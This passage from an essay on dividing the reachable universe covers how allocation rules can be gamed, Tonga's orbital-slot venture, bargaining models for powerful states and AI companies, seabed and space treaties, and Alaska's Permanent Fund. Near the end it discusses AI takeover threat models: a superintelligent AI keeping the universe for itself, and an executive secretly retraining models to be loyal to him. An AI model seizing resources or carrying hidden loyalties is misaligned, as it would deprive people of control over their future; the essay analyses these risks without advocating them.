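If shares were proportional to stated needs, for instance, a community could double its claim and get nearly twice as much. Exaggerating doesn't help under the rule that gives everyone an equal amount, but nobody more than they claim. A community that wants 100 galaxies and gets them gains nothing from a larger claim, and one that wants more than the equal amount can't get more by claiming more. But this is the rule that let two creditors gain by shifting a claim between them. So drafters may have to choose between a rule people can exploit by exaggerating and one they can exploit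 by regrouping.

If galaxies went to whoever would benefit most, a group could use advanced technology to create minds that benefit enormously from them, or that want them more intensely than any human wants anything. A lie detector wouldn't prevent this, since these minds would be telling the truth. Shulman and Bostrom think it is likely to become possible to create minds that benefit this much. They find it harder to say what such intense desires would mean, because there is no agreed way to compare the strength of two beings' desires.

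People can also bluff in trade. In the earlier example, the Expanders would have given up their 50 nearby galaxies for anything over 50 of the Stewards' 5,000 remote ones. If they convincingly pretended to value each nearby galaxy as much as 80 remote ones, they could demand 4,000. The Stewards would still accept, since their score would rise from 550 to 1,010. But if both sides bluff, they may fail to reach a deal that would have helped both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the item more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

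False membership is a more familiar kind of fraud. In Nigeria in the early 1960s, each region's seats in parliament depended on its population. The government threw out the 1962 census after politicians accused one another's regions of inflating their numbers. A new count in 1963 gave a population of 55.7 million, which many demographers thought was far too high. Under population-weighted shares, governments would count their own people, and each citizen they invented would be worth 2.5 galaxies.

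A single worldwide register would make it harder for people to register twice. India has enrolled more than a billion people in an identity system that uses fingerprints and iris scans to find duplicates. A worldwide register wouldn't stop a community from paying people to register with it, and many people with no interest in galaxies might accept a small payment. If the register is secret, the community can't check whether the people it paid registered as agreed. Digital minds have no fingerprints, so a register would need a record of how each one was made.

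### Tonga's orbital slots and flags of convenience

Small states have already found ways to profit from rules that treat all states alike. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above the same point on the equator. In 1990 there was room for about 180 such satellites using the same frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates orbital slots, let almost any government reserve an unused slot for free, without showing that it could pay for a satellite.

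van Fossen (1999), in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*, describes how Tonga used this. Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at the satellite organization Intelsat, noticed that it had neglected to claim slots over Asia and the Pacific. He approached Tonga's king in 1987. Two years later a company called Tongasat became Tonga's exclusive agent for 50 years, with the king's daughter as its largest shareholder. On 23 March 1990, Tonga claimed 16 slots, almost 9 percent of the world total. The plan was to rent them out for about $2 million a year each.

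Intelsat objected, and five of its member countries protested that Tonga wanted to hoard slots for profit. In 1991 Tonga agreed to keep six and give up the rest, but it soon added three more. Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people, became the sixth-largest holder in the world, with 5 percent of the slots and less than 0.002 percent of the world's population.

Tonga had no satellites of its own. An Indiana company incorporated on the Caribbean island of Nevis leased slots from Tongasat and planned to fill them with cheap Russian satellites. The first moved into place in 1993 as Tonga Star 1. Van Fossen compares the arrangement to a flag of convenience, under which shipowners register their vessels in a country with low fees and light rules. Tonga's customers were similarly paying to use its legal status as a state.

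Tonga's claims can be partly defended, because the rich countries had taken most of the slots under the same first-come rule, and service from satellites in Tonga's slots was considerably cheaper. But van Fossen found that the venture benefited members of the ruling elite and did little for the country's development. The journalist Michael Field writes that millions of dollars that should have reached the treasury disappeared, and that the company no longer exists.

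A rule that owners must use what they claim may not prevent hoarding. Tonga moved an old satellite into one of its orbital slots, and according to Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003), skeptics could call the satellite a placeholder meant to keep the agency from taking the slot back. Someone could hold a galaxy the same way with one small probe.

Filing through Tonga continued after Tongasat's heyday, on a much larger scale. The American company SpaceX filed plans for nearly 30,000 satellites through Tonga, as de Selding reported in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network* (2023).

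Seabed mining works in a similar way, because a company needs a state to sponsor it and can acquire that state's nationality by registering a subsidiary there. The Metals Company gained access to three reserved areas of about 75,000 square kilometres each through Nauru, Tonga and, formerly, Kiribati. In its 2011 advice on sponsorship, the international tribunal warned against sponsoring states "of convenience". It said that rich and poor sponsors have the same basic duties, so that companies can't escape strict rules by setting up in a poor country. But a small government may struggle to supervise a foreign company that has far more money and expertise. The company can also turn to another state, as The Metals Company did in 2025 when it applied for a mining permit from the United States, which has never joined the seabed convention.

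If every state held an equal share of the universe, Tonga would have about 104 million galaxies, and companies would compete to rent them from whoever controlled its government. If shares were based on population, Tonga would have about 250,000 galaxies.

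## Which division powerful actors would accept

Even a rule that nobody can game fails if someone is strong enough to ignore it and would gain by doing so. Governments, AI companies and very rich people will compare what a rule offers them with what they expect to get without it. They might expect first possession, where whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. Or they might expect shares to follow current wealth, because the people who own most of the world's assets would pay for the probes or buy the claims.

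### What each actor would get

*If the stars were given out today* calculates shares in proportion to wealth. It divides 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars by about $450 trillion of personal wealth, which gives 4.4 million stars per dollar, or one galaxy of 100 billion stars for every $22,500. (If people only ever settle the Milky Way, the share is one star for every $4,500.) An equal share of 2.5 galaxies therefore corresponds to about $56,000 of wealth, and anyone with less than that would do better under equal shares.

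| Net worth | How many people | Galaxies per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% of the world | 0.03 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 0.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 6 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 79 |
| $1 billion to $50 billion | 2,638 people | 190,000 |
| Over $50 billion | 26 people | 4.6 million |

The United States' share varies greatly with the rule. Dividing by population would give it about 4.2 percent, or 840 million galaxies. Dividing by economic output would give it about 26 percent, or 5.2 billion galaxies, at market exchange rates, but 15 percent after adjusting for prices. Dividing by personal wealth would give it roughly 35 percent, or 7 billion galaxies, while equal shares for 193 states would give it 0.52 percent, or 104 million.

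The next table compares four kinds of actor.

| | Persons, or communities by membership | States by population | Equal states | Current wealth | First possession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 840 million, held by its people | 840 million, held by its government | 104 million | 7 billion | Possibly nearly all |
| China | 3.4 billion, held by its people | 3.4 billion, held by its government | 104 million | 4 billion | Nearly all or nearly none |
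| AI company worth $1 trillion | None | None | None | 44 million, for its shareholders | Possibly nearly all, if no state stops it |
| Person with $100 billion | 2.5 | None directly | None directly | 4.4 million | Whatever their company takes |

China would get about the same share whether resources were divided by population or by economic output, while the United States would get six times as much by output as by population. Equal shares for every state would give the world's two largest economies only about 1 percent between them. Giving shares to persons instead of population-weighted states wouldn't change either country's total, but it would take control away from the governments that have to sign the treaty.

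The very rich might accept equal personal shares if owners could sell them. At $25,000 a galaxy, someone with $100 billion could buy 4 million galaxies, nearly as many as they would get if galaxies were divided by wealth. So a ban on sales, which protects poor owners, would also remove the main reason for rich people to agree.

Rich people can't count on keeping their current share of wealth either. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that voters might tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats much more heavily than they tax today's entrepreneurs. The world's 3,000 or so billionaires also can't settle 400 billion stars by themselves. If they need settlers, the settlers can bargain for better terms, though billionaires who could create their own settlers wouldn't have to bargain.

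### How far a lead in space would go

Dividing resources by first possession appeals most to actors who expect to get there first. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out of space. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites. Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the capability for space dominance but hold back from using it.

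If probes can copy themselves, a rival with 1 percent of launch capacity could still send one, so an actor with the other 99 percent wouldn't necessarily have a 99 percent chance of owning the universe. The lead would matter more inside the solar system, where the first to arrive would get scarce orbits, more chances to learn from failure, and material it wouldn't have to launch from Earth.

A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a country far behind on Earth could also overtake the leading economy by being first to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, though it would need a huge investment or a head start. SpaceX owns most American launch capacity, so the US government would first have to make sure that an American lead didn't belong to SpaceX alone.

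### How large a share is enough

Suppose an actor thinks it has a chance p of taking everything in a conflict, and would otherwise get nothing. Let u(s) be the value it places on a share s, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If fighting costs nothing, it accepts s when

u(s) ≥ p

If an actor's utility is proportional to its share, and it has a 60 percent chance of winning all the resources, it accepts no less than 60 percent of them. If its utility is the square root of its share, it accepts as little as 36 percent, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. If its values come close to saturating, so that its utility is the tenth root of its share, it accepts about 0.6 percent.

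If a rival has the other 40 percent chance and both have linear values, their minimum shares add up to 100 percent, so only one split is possible and it leaves nothing for anyone else. With square-root utility, they need 36 and 16 percent, which leaves 48 percent to divide between themselves or give to others.

With more rivals, the square-root minimums add up to p₁² + p₂² + p₃² and so on, the same formula competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. Ten equal rivals need only 10 percent between them, while two rivals with chances of 90 and 10 percent need 82 percent. Powerful actors would therefore most easily accept a division that is generous to everyone else when power is widely spread. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would help by letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders before anyone builds superintelligence.

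If fighting would destroy a fraction c of the resources, the smallest share a rival would accept falls to p(1 − c) with linear values and p²(1 − c) with square-root utility. At c = 10 percent, rivals with linear values and 60 and 40 percent chances of winning would accept 54 and 36 percent, which leaves 10 percent to bargain over. A nuclear war could leave the winner with almost nothing, so the prospect of one would make even a small share attractive. The Forethought episode also discusses whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. If it could, the leader would have less to lose from a fight and would demand more.

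The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why wars happen even though a settlement would usually be better for both sides. Two of his main reasons are that the sides may disagree about who would win and may not trust each other's promises. Suppose two rivals each think they have a 60 percent chance of winning everything. With linear values, they demand 120 percent of the resources in total, so no deal is possible unless a fight would destroy at least a sixth of them. With square-root utility, they demand 72 percent in total and can still agree.

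The next table applies the model to the United States. For each share, it lists the highest chance the country could have of taking everything and still accept that share.

| Basis of the US share | Share | Linear values, free conflict | Square root, free conflict | Square root, half destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal states | 0.52% | 0.5% | 7% | 10% |
| Population | 4.2% | 4.2% | 20% | 29% |
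| Output, adjusted for prices | 15% | 15% | 39% | 55% |
| Output, market rates | 26% | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Personal wealth | 35% | 35% | 59% | 84% |

An American government that expects to dominate space would reject a population share in every column. But if its utility were the tenth root of its share, it would accept even an equal state share when it had a 59 percent chance of taking everything. Acceptance therefore depends at least as much on whether leaders' values saturate as on the weighting rule. Nobody knows how leaders would value billions of galaxies.

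A state's values may not saturate, because a government with more galaxies than its people could ever enjoy may still worry that a rival with ten times as many could use them to attack. The guards Forethought proposes for every probe would make a smaller share easier to accept if both sides trusted them to stop an attack.

### Agreeing before anyone leads

Uncertainty about who will lead can make a fair deal easier to reach. Suppose two powers are equally likely to take the lead, and whichever does will later negotiate a 90 percent share and leave the other power 10 percent. If each power's utility is the square root of its share, waiting has an expected utility of about 0.63, the average of √0.9 and √0.1. A guaranteed 40 percent share has the same utility, so each power would prefer an equal split today. But once the leader has a 90 percent chance of taking everything, it will refuse any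 share below 81 percent.

Powers with linear values gain nothing from this kind of insurance, since waiting is worth 50 percent to each. But they would still gain by avoiding a dangerous race. If the race had a 20 percent chance of a disaster that left everyone with nothing, waiting would be worth only 40 percent. According to *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, the AI Futures Project's supplement on space governance argues that people who expect shares to follow bargaining power will spend the most dangerous years of AI development competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk.

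This argument can persuade only governments that think they might lose. In November 2026, President Trump issued a proclamation asserting America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law (Dinner 2026, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*). China's position paper from the month before calls the peaceful use of space a common ideal of all humanity (Xinhua 2026, *关于加强外空治理的中国立场*). Such statements are easy to make and may not indicate what either government would sign. Still, a president who really expected permanent American superiority would see little reason to insure against losing.

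A fair early deal also has to hold after one side pulls ahead. Suppose two powers agree to split everything equally, and then one gains a 90 percent chance of taking it all. If it values resources linearly, it will keep its promise only if a fight would destroy at least 44 percent of them. With square-root utility, the figure is 38 percent. Otherwise, the deal needs an enforcer that the leader can't overpower, and the powers would have to build it before either had the lead.

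Early deals can also be bad. *Carving up the future* describes how Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, when they had no maps and didn't yet know that he had found a new continent. Not knowing what they were giving up probably helped them agree. But they didn't consult the people who lived in the Americas, and England and France never accepted the line. The line also covered only one side of the globe, so Spain and Portugal later had to settle who owned the spice islands of Southeast Asia. In 1529, Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give up its claim.

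*Carving up the future* argues that it is much too soon to divide the solar system. It recommends drafting principles in public now, because negotiators under time pressure tend to borrow whatever text already exists. It suggests starting with futures that almost everyone wants to rule out, such as rule by immortal, sadistic dictators. Powerful actors could agree to rule these out without giving up much, and the size of the shares could be decided later, when people know more.

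### What states have refused, and what they have signed

The United States has already turned down a large scheme for sharing resources. President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention because of its rules for the deep seabed. Those rules would have required mining companies to share technology and limited how much they could produce. They also did not guarantee the United States a seat on the Seabed Authority's Council, and they let three quarters of the members eventually change the rules for everyone, including states that voted no.

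But in 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile zone off the American coast, as the convention allows. He accepted the part that gives shares to states, under which the United States got one of the largest zones in the world, and rejected the part that gives the resources to humanity as a whole.

The 1994 Agreement dealt with most of his objections. It removed the compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, and dropped the provision that let three quarters of members impose new rules. It reserved a Council seat for the country with the largest economy when the convention came into force, the United States. It also gave small groups of states with a special interest in seabed minerals a way to block decisions. For example, any three of the four members representing the largest consumers can block a decision.

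Under the new terms, the seabed still belonged to humanity as a whole. Germany, France, Japan, Britain, China and Russia all joined within about three years, so the main obstacle for them had evidently been the old terms rather than who owned the seabed.

The United States signed the 1994 Agreement but never ratified it. Ratification takes two thirds of the Senate, and in 2012, 34 senators, just enough to block it, said they would vote no. Some objected to any international body with power over American companies, or to paying it royalties. The improved terms had won over presidents of both parties but not these senators. The bargaining model treats a state as a single actor, so it leaves out the need to satisfy everyone within the state who can block a treaty.

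Congress was willing to pay other countries a small share of the value of minerals mined from the seabed. Its 1980 seabed mining law included a tax of about 0.75 percent of the minerals' value, to fund those payments if the United States joined a treaty. The tax lapsed in 1990.

In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under that law, including for areas outside any country's waters. The Metals Company applied within a week, and China called the order a violation of international law. In January 2026, the US ocean agency let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together, and The Metals Company filed a new application for about 65,000 square kilometres. The Authority can do little to stop the United States, which is powerful and never joined it.

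Treaties about space have a similar record. The major powers still haven't joined the Moon Agreement, which has had 17 members since Saudi Arabia left in 2024. Trump declared in 2020 that the United States doesn't regard space as a global commons. The 2015 American law on space mining disclaims national ownership of the Moon and other celestial bodies.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched with seven partners in 2020, are far more popular. They aren't legally binding. They state that extracting resources isn't in itself national appropriation, and they provide for safety zones around operations. According to the Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Takes #2*, 76 countries had signed by October 2026, while 13 had joined the lunar research station led by China and Russia. Only five countries have landed on the Moon, and three of them, the United States, India and Japan, have signed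 the accords. The other 73 signatories accepted rules that mostly help those who get there first. But they gave up almost nothing by signing and gained closer ties to the American space program, so they might not accept the same rule for galaxies.

This record suggests that powerful states object most to outsiders deciding what their companies may do and what they must pay. A treaty could impose such terms whether it gave shares to persons, states or value communities. Personal shares have an advantage because no foreign majority would vote on how an American used a galaxy. But they would still give about 96 percent of the universe to people outside the United States, and no government has yet had to decide whether to accept such a treaty.

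### Should whoever gets there first keep everything?

If powerful actors will reject equal shares anyway, perhaps others should let them keep what they take. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, and they call common ownership and equal allocation of space illiberal. They think clear property rights over medium-sized bundles of resources tend to work best, even when the first to seize a resource keeps it.

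Their main reason is that the first owners needn't stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but Standard Oil and U.S. Steel don't dominate world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can make the best use of them, and an owner who holds out for a better price gives others a reason to invent substitutes. Democracies can also break up monopolies and tax the rich.

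This seems unlikely to work for galaxies. People could replace oil with other fuels, but matter and energy in general have no obvious substitute. Standard Oil also faced a government strong enough to break it up in 1911. A company or state that controlled most of the Sun's energy might be stronger than any government that tried to tax it.

Goldstein and Salib object that equal shares make resources harder to use, because buyers have to negotiate with many small owners and any one of them can hold out. But elsewhere in the paper, they expect AI to make negotiation much cheaper. They note that if negotiating costs almost nothing, people will bargain their way to efficient uses whoever owns the resources at first, and the main remaining question will be who starts with what. If so, equal shares would be about as efficient as first possession and much fairer.

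They have a better answer to the worry that owners with linear values have nothing to trade. One civilization could specialize in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and both would gain from trading. They add that every year of delay puts more of the universe out of reach, though on Ord's figures that loss is tiny. Better propulsion could matter far more, since doubling probe speed from 10 to 20 percent of light speed would bring eight times as many galaxies within reach. A leader might therefore share galaxies with a rival whose engineers could help it reach many more.

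Goldstein and Salib also question deals that AI systems would enforce indefinitely. Contracts, elections and laws already let people make commitments, and it isn't clear to them why anyone would want much stronger ones. A power that expects to fall behind would have a good reason to want them, because ordinary commitments work only while someone can punish the leading power for breaking them.

Their own account of democracy describes this problem, using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, rich elites promise to share their wealth when a revolution threatens, but the poor don't believe them, since the elites can stop paying once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take back. But a vote would give people little protection against a leader in another star system, or one who had an army of machines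 and no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

Bostrom (2025) suggests a way to spread the gains without asking the powerful to give up their property. Companies would develop advanced AI within a framework set by governments, and people around the world could buy shares in these companies. The companies might well accept this, since they would get investment and some protection against expropriation. If one of them later claimed a billion galaxies, its foreign shareholders would own part of those galaxies. But the 39.5 percent of people with less than $10,000 each have 0.5 percent of the world's wealth between them, so they couldn't buy much.

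### Whether a share would stay with its owner

Powerful actors who accept a division might later take back what they gave. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control over capital they give ordinary people. Relying on charity gives them none. A universal basic income gives them cash and a vote, and a sovereign wealth fund lets the state own assets for them. Under universal basic capital, people own assets themselves. At the top of the ranking, each owner also has a switch that can shut down or destroy their equipment.

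The same scale applies to galaxies, since a government could easily grant people the right to an income from a galaxy but could also easily cancel it. Trammell and Ho explain that democracy may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers, who could strike. If machines do all the work, people will lose that power, and a switch that let each person disable part of the economy would restore something like it. In the bargaining model, the ability to destroy whatever someone tries to steal raises c and makes seizure less attractive. But it would clearly be dangerous if billions of people could each wreck part of the economy, or a galaxy.

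Trammell and Ho think the worry may be overdone, since rich countries have continued to make large payments to elderly and disabled people who earn little from work. This is somewhat reassuring, but taxpayers in those countries expect to grow old themselves and may have parents who depend on the payments. A power that controlled distant galaxies might have no such connection to the people it had promised to share them with.

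Some people doubt that any human claims would survive. Simon Lermen argues in *on owning galaxies* that property always depends on somebody's power to defend it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they were stronger. A superintelligent AI would be far stronger than any human institution, so it could keep the universe for itself. Even if many AIs recognized one another's property, they would have no reason to include humans. And an AI that cared about humanity wouldn't preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

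In a reply to *on owning galaxies*, Alexander agrees that nobody gets anything if AI turns against humans. But he thinks AI might follow its developer's published specification, which would require it to serve users well and obey the law. Today's institutions could then develop into whatever comes next, and money might keep its value. Companies have little reason to build an AI that redistributes everything, and policymakers would have little time to replace the existing order.

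Alexander also doubts that the head of an AI company could secretly make its AI loyal to himself. The executive would need to replace his safety staff with loyal and extremely competent people, retrain every important model without anyone reporting it, and have a lead so large that no government or rival could stop him. But one commenter pointed out that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing people loyal to him, and another worried that a whole company might turn its AI against the rest of the world. Answering another objection, Alexander said that a takeover would need help from at least some existing leaders in government and business, who might want money to keep its value.

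Lermen is right that a legal title wouldn't restrain a hostile superintelligence. But Alexander describes a way claims could survive, and Lermen shows only that it depends on solving a very hard problem, not that it is impossible. If AIs follow human instructions, people will still have to decide how to divide the universe. Lermen's point about a caring AI also weakens the case for dividing shares by wealth, since rich people who expect such an AI to redistribute their assets have less to lose by accepting equal shares now.

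These doubts make a deal harder only if agreed shares are more likely to be lost than seized ones. Suppose an agreed share survives with probability q, while anything an actor seizes and guards itself is safe. An actor who values resources linearly and loses nothing by fighting then demands a share of p/q. With p at 60 percent and q at 80 percent, it wants 75 percent, and if q is below 60 percent, no share is enough. But a hostile superintelligence would take conquered galaxies as readily as agreed ones, so that risk lowers the value of both options equally and gives nobody a reason to prefer conquest. The danger that a rival will break its promise affects only the agreed share, so it is the more serious obstacle to a deal.

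## Combining the units in one rule

Governments have little reason to sign a treaty that gives shares to persons, but one that gives shares to states offers citizens little protection from their governments. A treaty can try to avoid both problems by dividing title, benefits and decision-making power among different units.

Alaska and Norway already do this with oil money, which they keep in government-owned funds. As Trammell and Ho note, Alaska pays out income in cash, while Norway spends it on public services. So only Alaskans can individually choose what to buy with the money. Individuals don't choose the investments in either place. Norway's government, for example, bars its fund from owning tobacco companies, whatever individual Norwegians think of smoking.

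Forethought asks how much of space individuals should own and how much people should govern collectively, and says it has no good answer. These are three possible combinations:

| Combination | Who holds title | Who benefits | Who decides on use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State trust | States | Every person equally | Governments |
| Pooled personal shares | Persons | The owners | Communities that owners join by contract |
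| Ninety-ten split | Persons hold 90%, states 10% | Owners, and whoever each state chooses | Owners for 90%, governments for 10% |

### States as trustees

In a state trust, governments would hold galaxies in proportion to population and pay every resident an equal part of the income. Governments would accept a treaty on these terms more easily than one that gives shares to individuals, because they would keep control. Since holdings depend on population, a state would gain nothing by splitting into smaller ones.

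Trammell and Ho give two further reasons for public ownership. A large fund may get access to investments that small owners can't, and it can use its shareholder votes, while millions of small owners would struggle to coordinate theirs. The fund also keeps those votes, and its dividends, if a company moves abroad, which could matter for companies that leave Earth.

If only residents qualify for the payment, people who emigrate lose it. If emigrants keep it, they depend on a government they may no longer be able to vote out.

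Internal minorities do badly. The 400 outvoted people in the worked example would receive the same income as their neighbours, but it would come from galaxies used according to views they reject. There may also be no income to share. If the majority wants wilderness, its galaxies produce nothing to pay out, and cargo could return to Earth from only about an eighth of the reachable volume. In the rest of that volume, the right to benefit is worth little to people on Earth without the right to decide. Paying every dividend on time also wouldn't stop a dictator from ruling everyone who lived in the country's galaxies.

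### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska shows that public title and personal benefit can work well together, but also that a government can easily reduce the benefit. In 1976 voters changed the state constitution to put at least 25 percent of certain revenues, mainly from oil and other minerals, into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's income but not its principal.

An ordinary law created the dividend in 1980. Its first version would have paid each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982 because it favoured long-term residents over newcomers, so Alaska paid everyone the same amount, $1,000.

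To qualify for Alaska's dividend, a person must have lived in the state for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay. Anyone who moves away for good loses it. Children also qualify, and Fortune (2025) describes a mother and two sons whose three payments would cover a $2,600 bill. People in prison for a felony don't qualify, though since September 2026 someone whose conviction a court has overturned can ask for dividends from earlier years.

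By law, the dividend should be

0.5 × 0.21 × (the fund's net income over five years) ÷ (number of recipients)

which is about half of an average year's income. The state followed this formula until the governor's 2016 veto, which cut the payment from more than $2,000 to $1,022. A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, sued along with two former legislators. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them because the constitution bars the state from reserving tax and similar revenue for a particular purpose, and the 1976 exception covered payments into the fund but not the use of its income. So the dividend has to compete in the budget each year like any other spending. Wielechowski warned that the legislature could now ignore the formula too, the Juneau Empire reported.

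It has done so repeatedly. In 2024 budget negotiators set the dividend at a quarter of what the state was drawing from the fund, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). That dividend was about $1,360, which implies a total draw of about $5,440 per recipient. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the smallest ever when adjusted for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The governor had proposed about $3,900.

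In 2026 the governor requested $2.37 billion for dividends. The House approved $992 million, or $1,500 each, and the final budget provided $674 million, or $1,000 each, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). Lawmakers added $200 per person to share extra oil revenue from the war with Iran, KSTK (2026) reported. Even with that addition, Alaskans got less than a third of the roughly $3,800 the formula would have paid.

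The legislature had a reason to cut the dividend, since Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax and gets more than 60 percent of its general-purpose budget from the fund (Smith 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). The House passed its draft budget by 21 votes to 19, with nearly $158 million in extra money for schools. Residents therefore get much of the missing dividend back as services, but they don't choose which ones.

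Politicians' needs may also influence payments. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). But this covers only a few elections, and wars raised oil prices in two of those years, 2022 and 2026.

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, but politicians decide the payment each year. The whole fund was worth $83 billion in 2025, or about $120,000 per recipient. A cosmic trust should protect the payment formula at least as strongly as title to the shares. It should also fund public services separately, so that a government short of money doesn't have to choose between dividends and schools.

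An independent trustee could make the payments automatically. In *Introducing Plan A*, governments give AI systems control over nuclear weapons once they are very certain the systems are aligned, while human leaders keep making ordinary policy. A similar system could pay dividends without letting any politician stop them. But whoever could reprogram it could stop the payments, so it would need to be at least as hard to change as a constitution.

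### Persons who pool their shares

If persons hold title and join communities by contract, dissenters keep control of their own galaxies, and people can leave on the terms of the contract. A community gains nothing by splitting, because shares follow its members. Copying people still needs a separate remedy, such as a rule that copies inherit from their creator's share. Governments would be harder to persuade, because a government that signs gives up control and receives no galaxies of its own.

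Minorities could lose much of their protection if many people never choose a community. Trammell and Ho note that people may manage capital poorly because they are used to living on their wages and trusting the state to look after them. Suppose 40 percent of each view's supporters in each state never choose, and their state manages their galaxies by majority rule. Z then gets 108 galaxies instead of 180, while X gets 516 and Y gets 376.

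A better default would leave those galaxies unused until their owners or heirs make a choice. Z would still start with 108, but its supporters could claim the other 72 later. The delay would waste little, since galaxies move out of reach so slowly.

### A tenth for states

The ninety-ten split keeps most of the benefits of personal shares and gives every government a share in return for signing. In the worked example, persons would divide 900 galaxies equally, and each of the three states would get a third of the other 100. X would get 414 galaxies from its supporters' personal shares and 33 from state A. Y would get 324 from personal shares and 67 from states B and C. Z would get 162, all from personal shares.

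The next table compares this with other ways of using the state part. The last two columns count each resident's equal part of their state's galaxies as their own.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Per resident of A | Per resident of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All to persons | 460 | 360 | 180 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% to states equally, majority rule | 447 | 391 | 162 | 0.96 | 1.23 |
| 10% to states by population, majority rule | 474 | 364 | 162 | 1 | 1 |
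| 10% to states equally, divided by support | 447 | 371 | 182 | 0.96 | 1.23 |

The split treats minorities worse than purely personal shares do, but it limits their loss, so Z loses 18 galaxies instead of all 180. People who leave a state keep their personal share but lose their part of the state's share. Equal state shares also reward states for dividing, since state A could raise its part from 33 galaxies to 50 by becoming two states.

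Whether the split is worth the loss depends on how much it raises the chance of agreement. Suppose a treaty with purely personal shares has a 50 percent chance of success, and failure leaves everyone with nothing. A supporter of Z with linear values should accept the split if it raises that chance above 55.6 percent, because 162 × 0.556 is about 180 × 0.5. A resident of A who cares only about the size of their own part should accept it if the chance rises above 52.3 percent. If failure would leave people with something, the chance has to rise further.

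Equal state shares would give most of this seemingly small concession to governments whose refusal would not sink the treaty. If states split a tenth of 20 billion galaxies equally, each of the 193 governments would get about 10 million. Including an equal portion of their government's share, a Tuvaluan would have about 1,090 galaxies and an Indian about 2.26. The United States, whose refusal could sink the treaty, would get about 766 million galaxies for its people and government together, compared with 840 million if everything went to persons.

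In the bargaining model, with square-root utility and no losses from fighting, the United States would accept purely personal shares if its chance of taking everything were at most about 20 percent. The equal state part lowers that limit slightly. If states instead divided their tenth by economic output at market rates, the United States would get about 1.28 billion galaxies, and the limit would rise to 25 percent. Even a state part that favours rich countries would change the decision only of a government already close to accepting.

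But a government that cares only about what it controls would compare 10 million galaxies with none, and might sign even though that would leave its citizens worse off.

A concession that seems modest at first can also have a larger effect later. In 1787 the small American states insisted on an equal vote in the Senate as a condition of union. In the first census, Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. California now has about 67 times as many as Wyoming, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote without its consent.

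Giving states a tenth of the shares is probably worthwhile if a government that could wreck the treaty won't sign otherwise. But the treaty should then divide that tenth by population, so that people in small states don't count for more, and require each state to divide its part among the views its residents hold. The first condition would give large states more shares, but the second would reduce their control over them, so negotiators may have to give up the second. Setting a fixed date for the states' shares to pass to persons would at least limit the damage.

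### Releasing the resources in stages

Whichever combination people choose, they could apply it to part of the endowment first. *AI 2040* raises the possibility of distributing a tenth now, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium and so on. With equal personal shares, the first tenth would give each of 8 billion people a quarter of a galaxy.

If the dates kept growing tenfold, people would distribute four tenths within 10,000 years, and the expansion of space would put about 30,000 galaxies out of reach in that time. But they would not distribute the last tenth for 10 billion years, when most of the galaxies reachable today would be beyond the range of any ship from Earth. Completing the schedule within a million years would avoid nearly all of that loss.

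If shares are handed out in stages, some mistakes can be fully corrected. Suppose the first rule gives shares to 8 billion humans, and people decide a century later that it should also have included 8 billion digital minds that already existed. An equal share for all 16 billion would be 1.25 galaxies. If the humans held 0.25 each by then, they could receive one more and each digital mind could receive 1.25, without anyone giving anything back. If people noticed the mistake only after six tenths of the galaxies had been handed out, the humans would already hold 1.5 each and the digital minds could get at most one each.

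Early holders might use their head start to prevent any correction. *Introducing Plan A* points out that if two rival economies start equal and one grows by 150 percent a year while the other grows by 100 percent, the first will be about nine times as large after ten years. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes an argument that, if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, an actor that holds more than half of all resources and doesn't trade will keep increasing its share.

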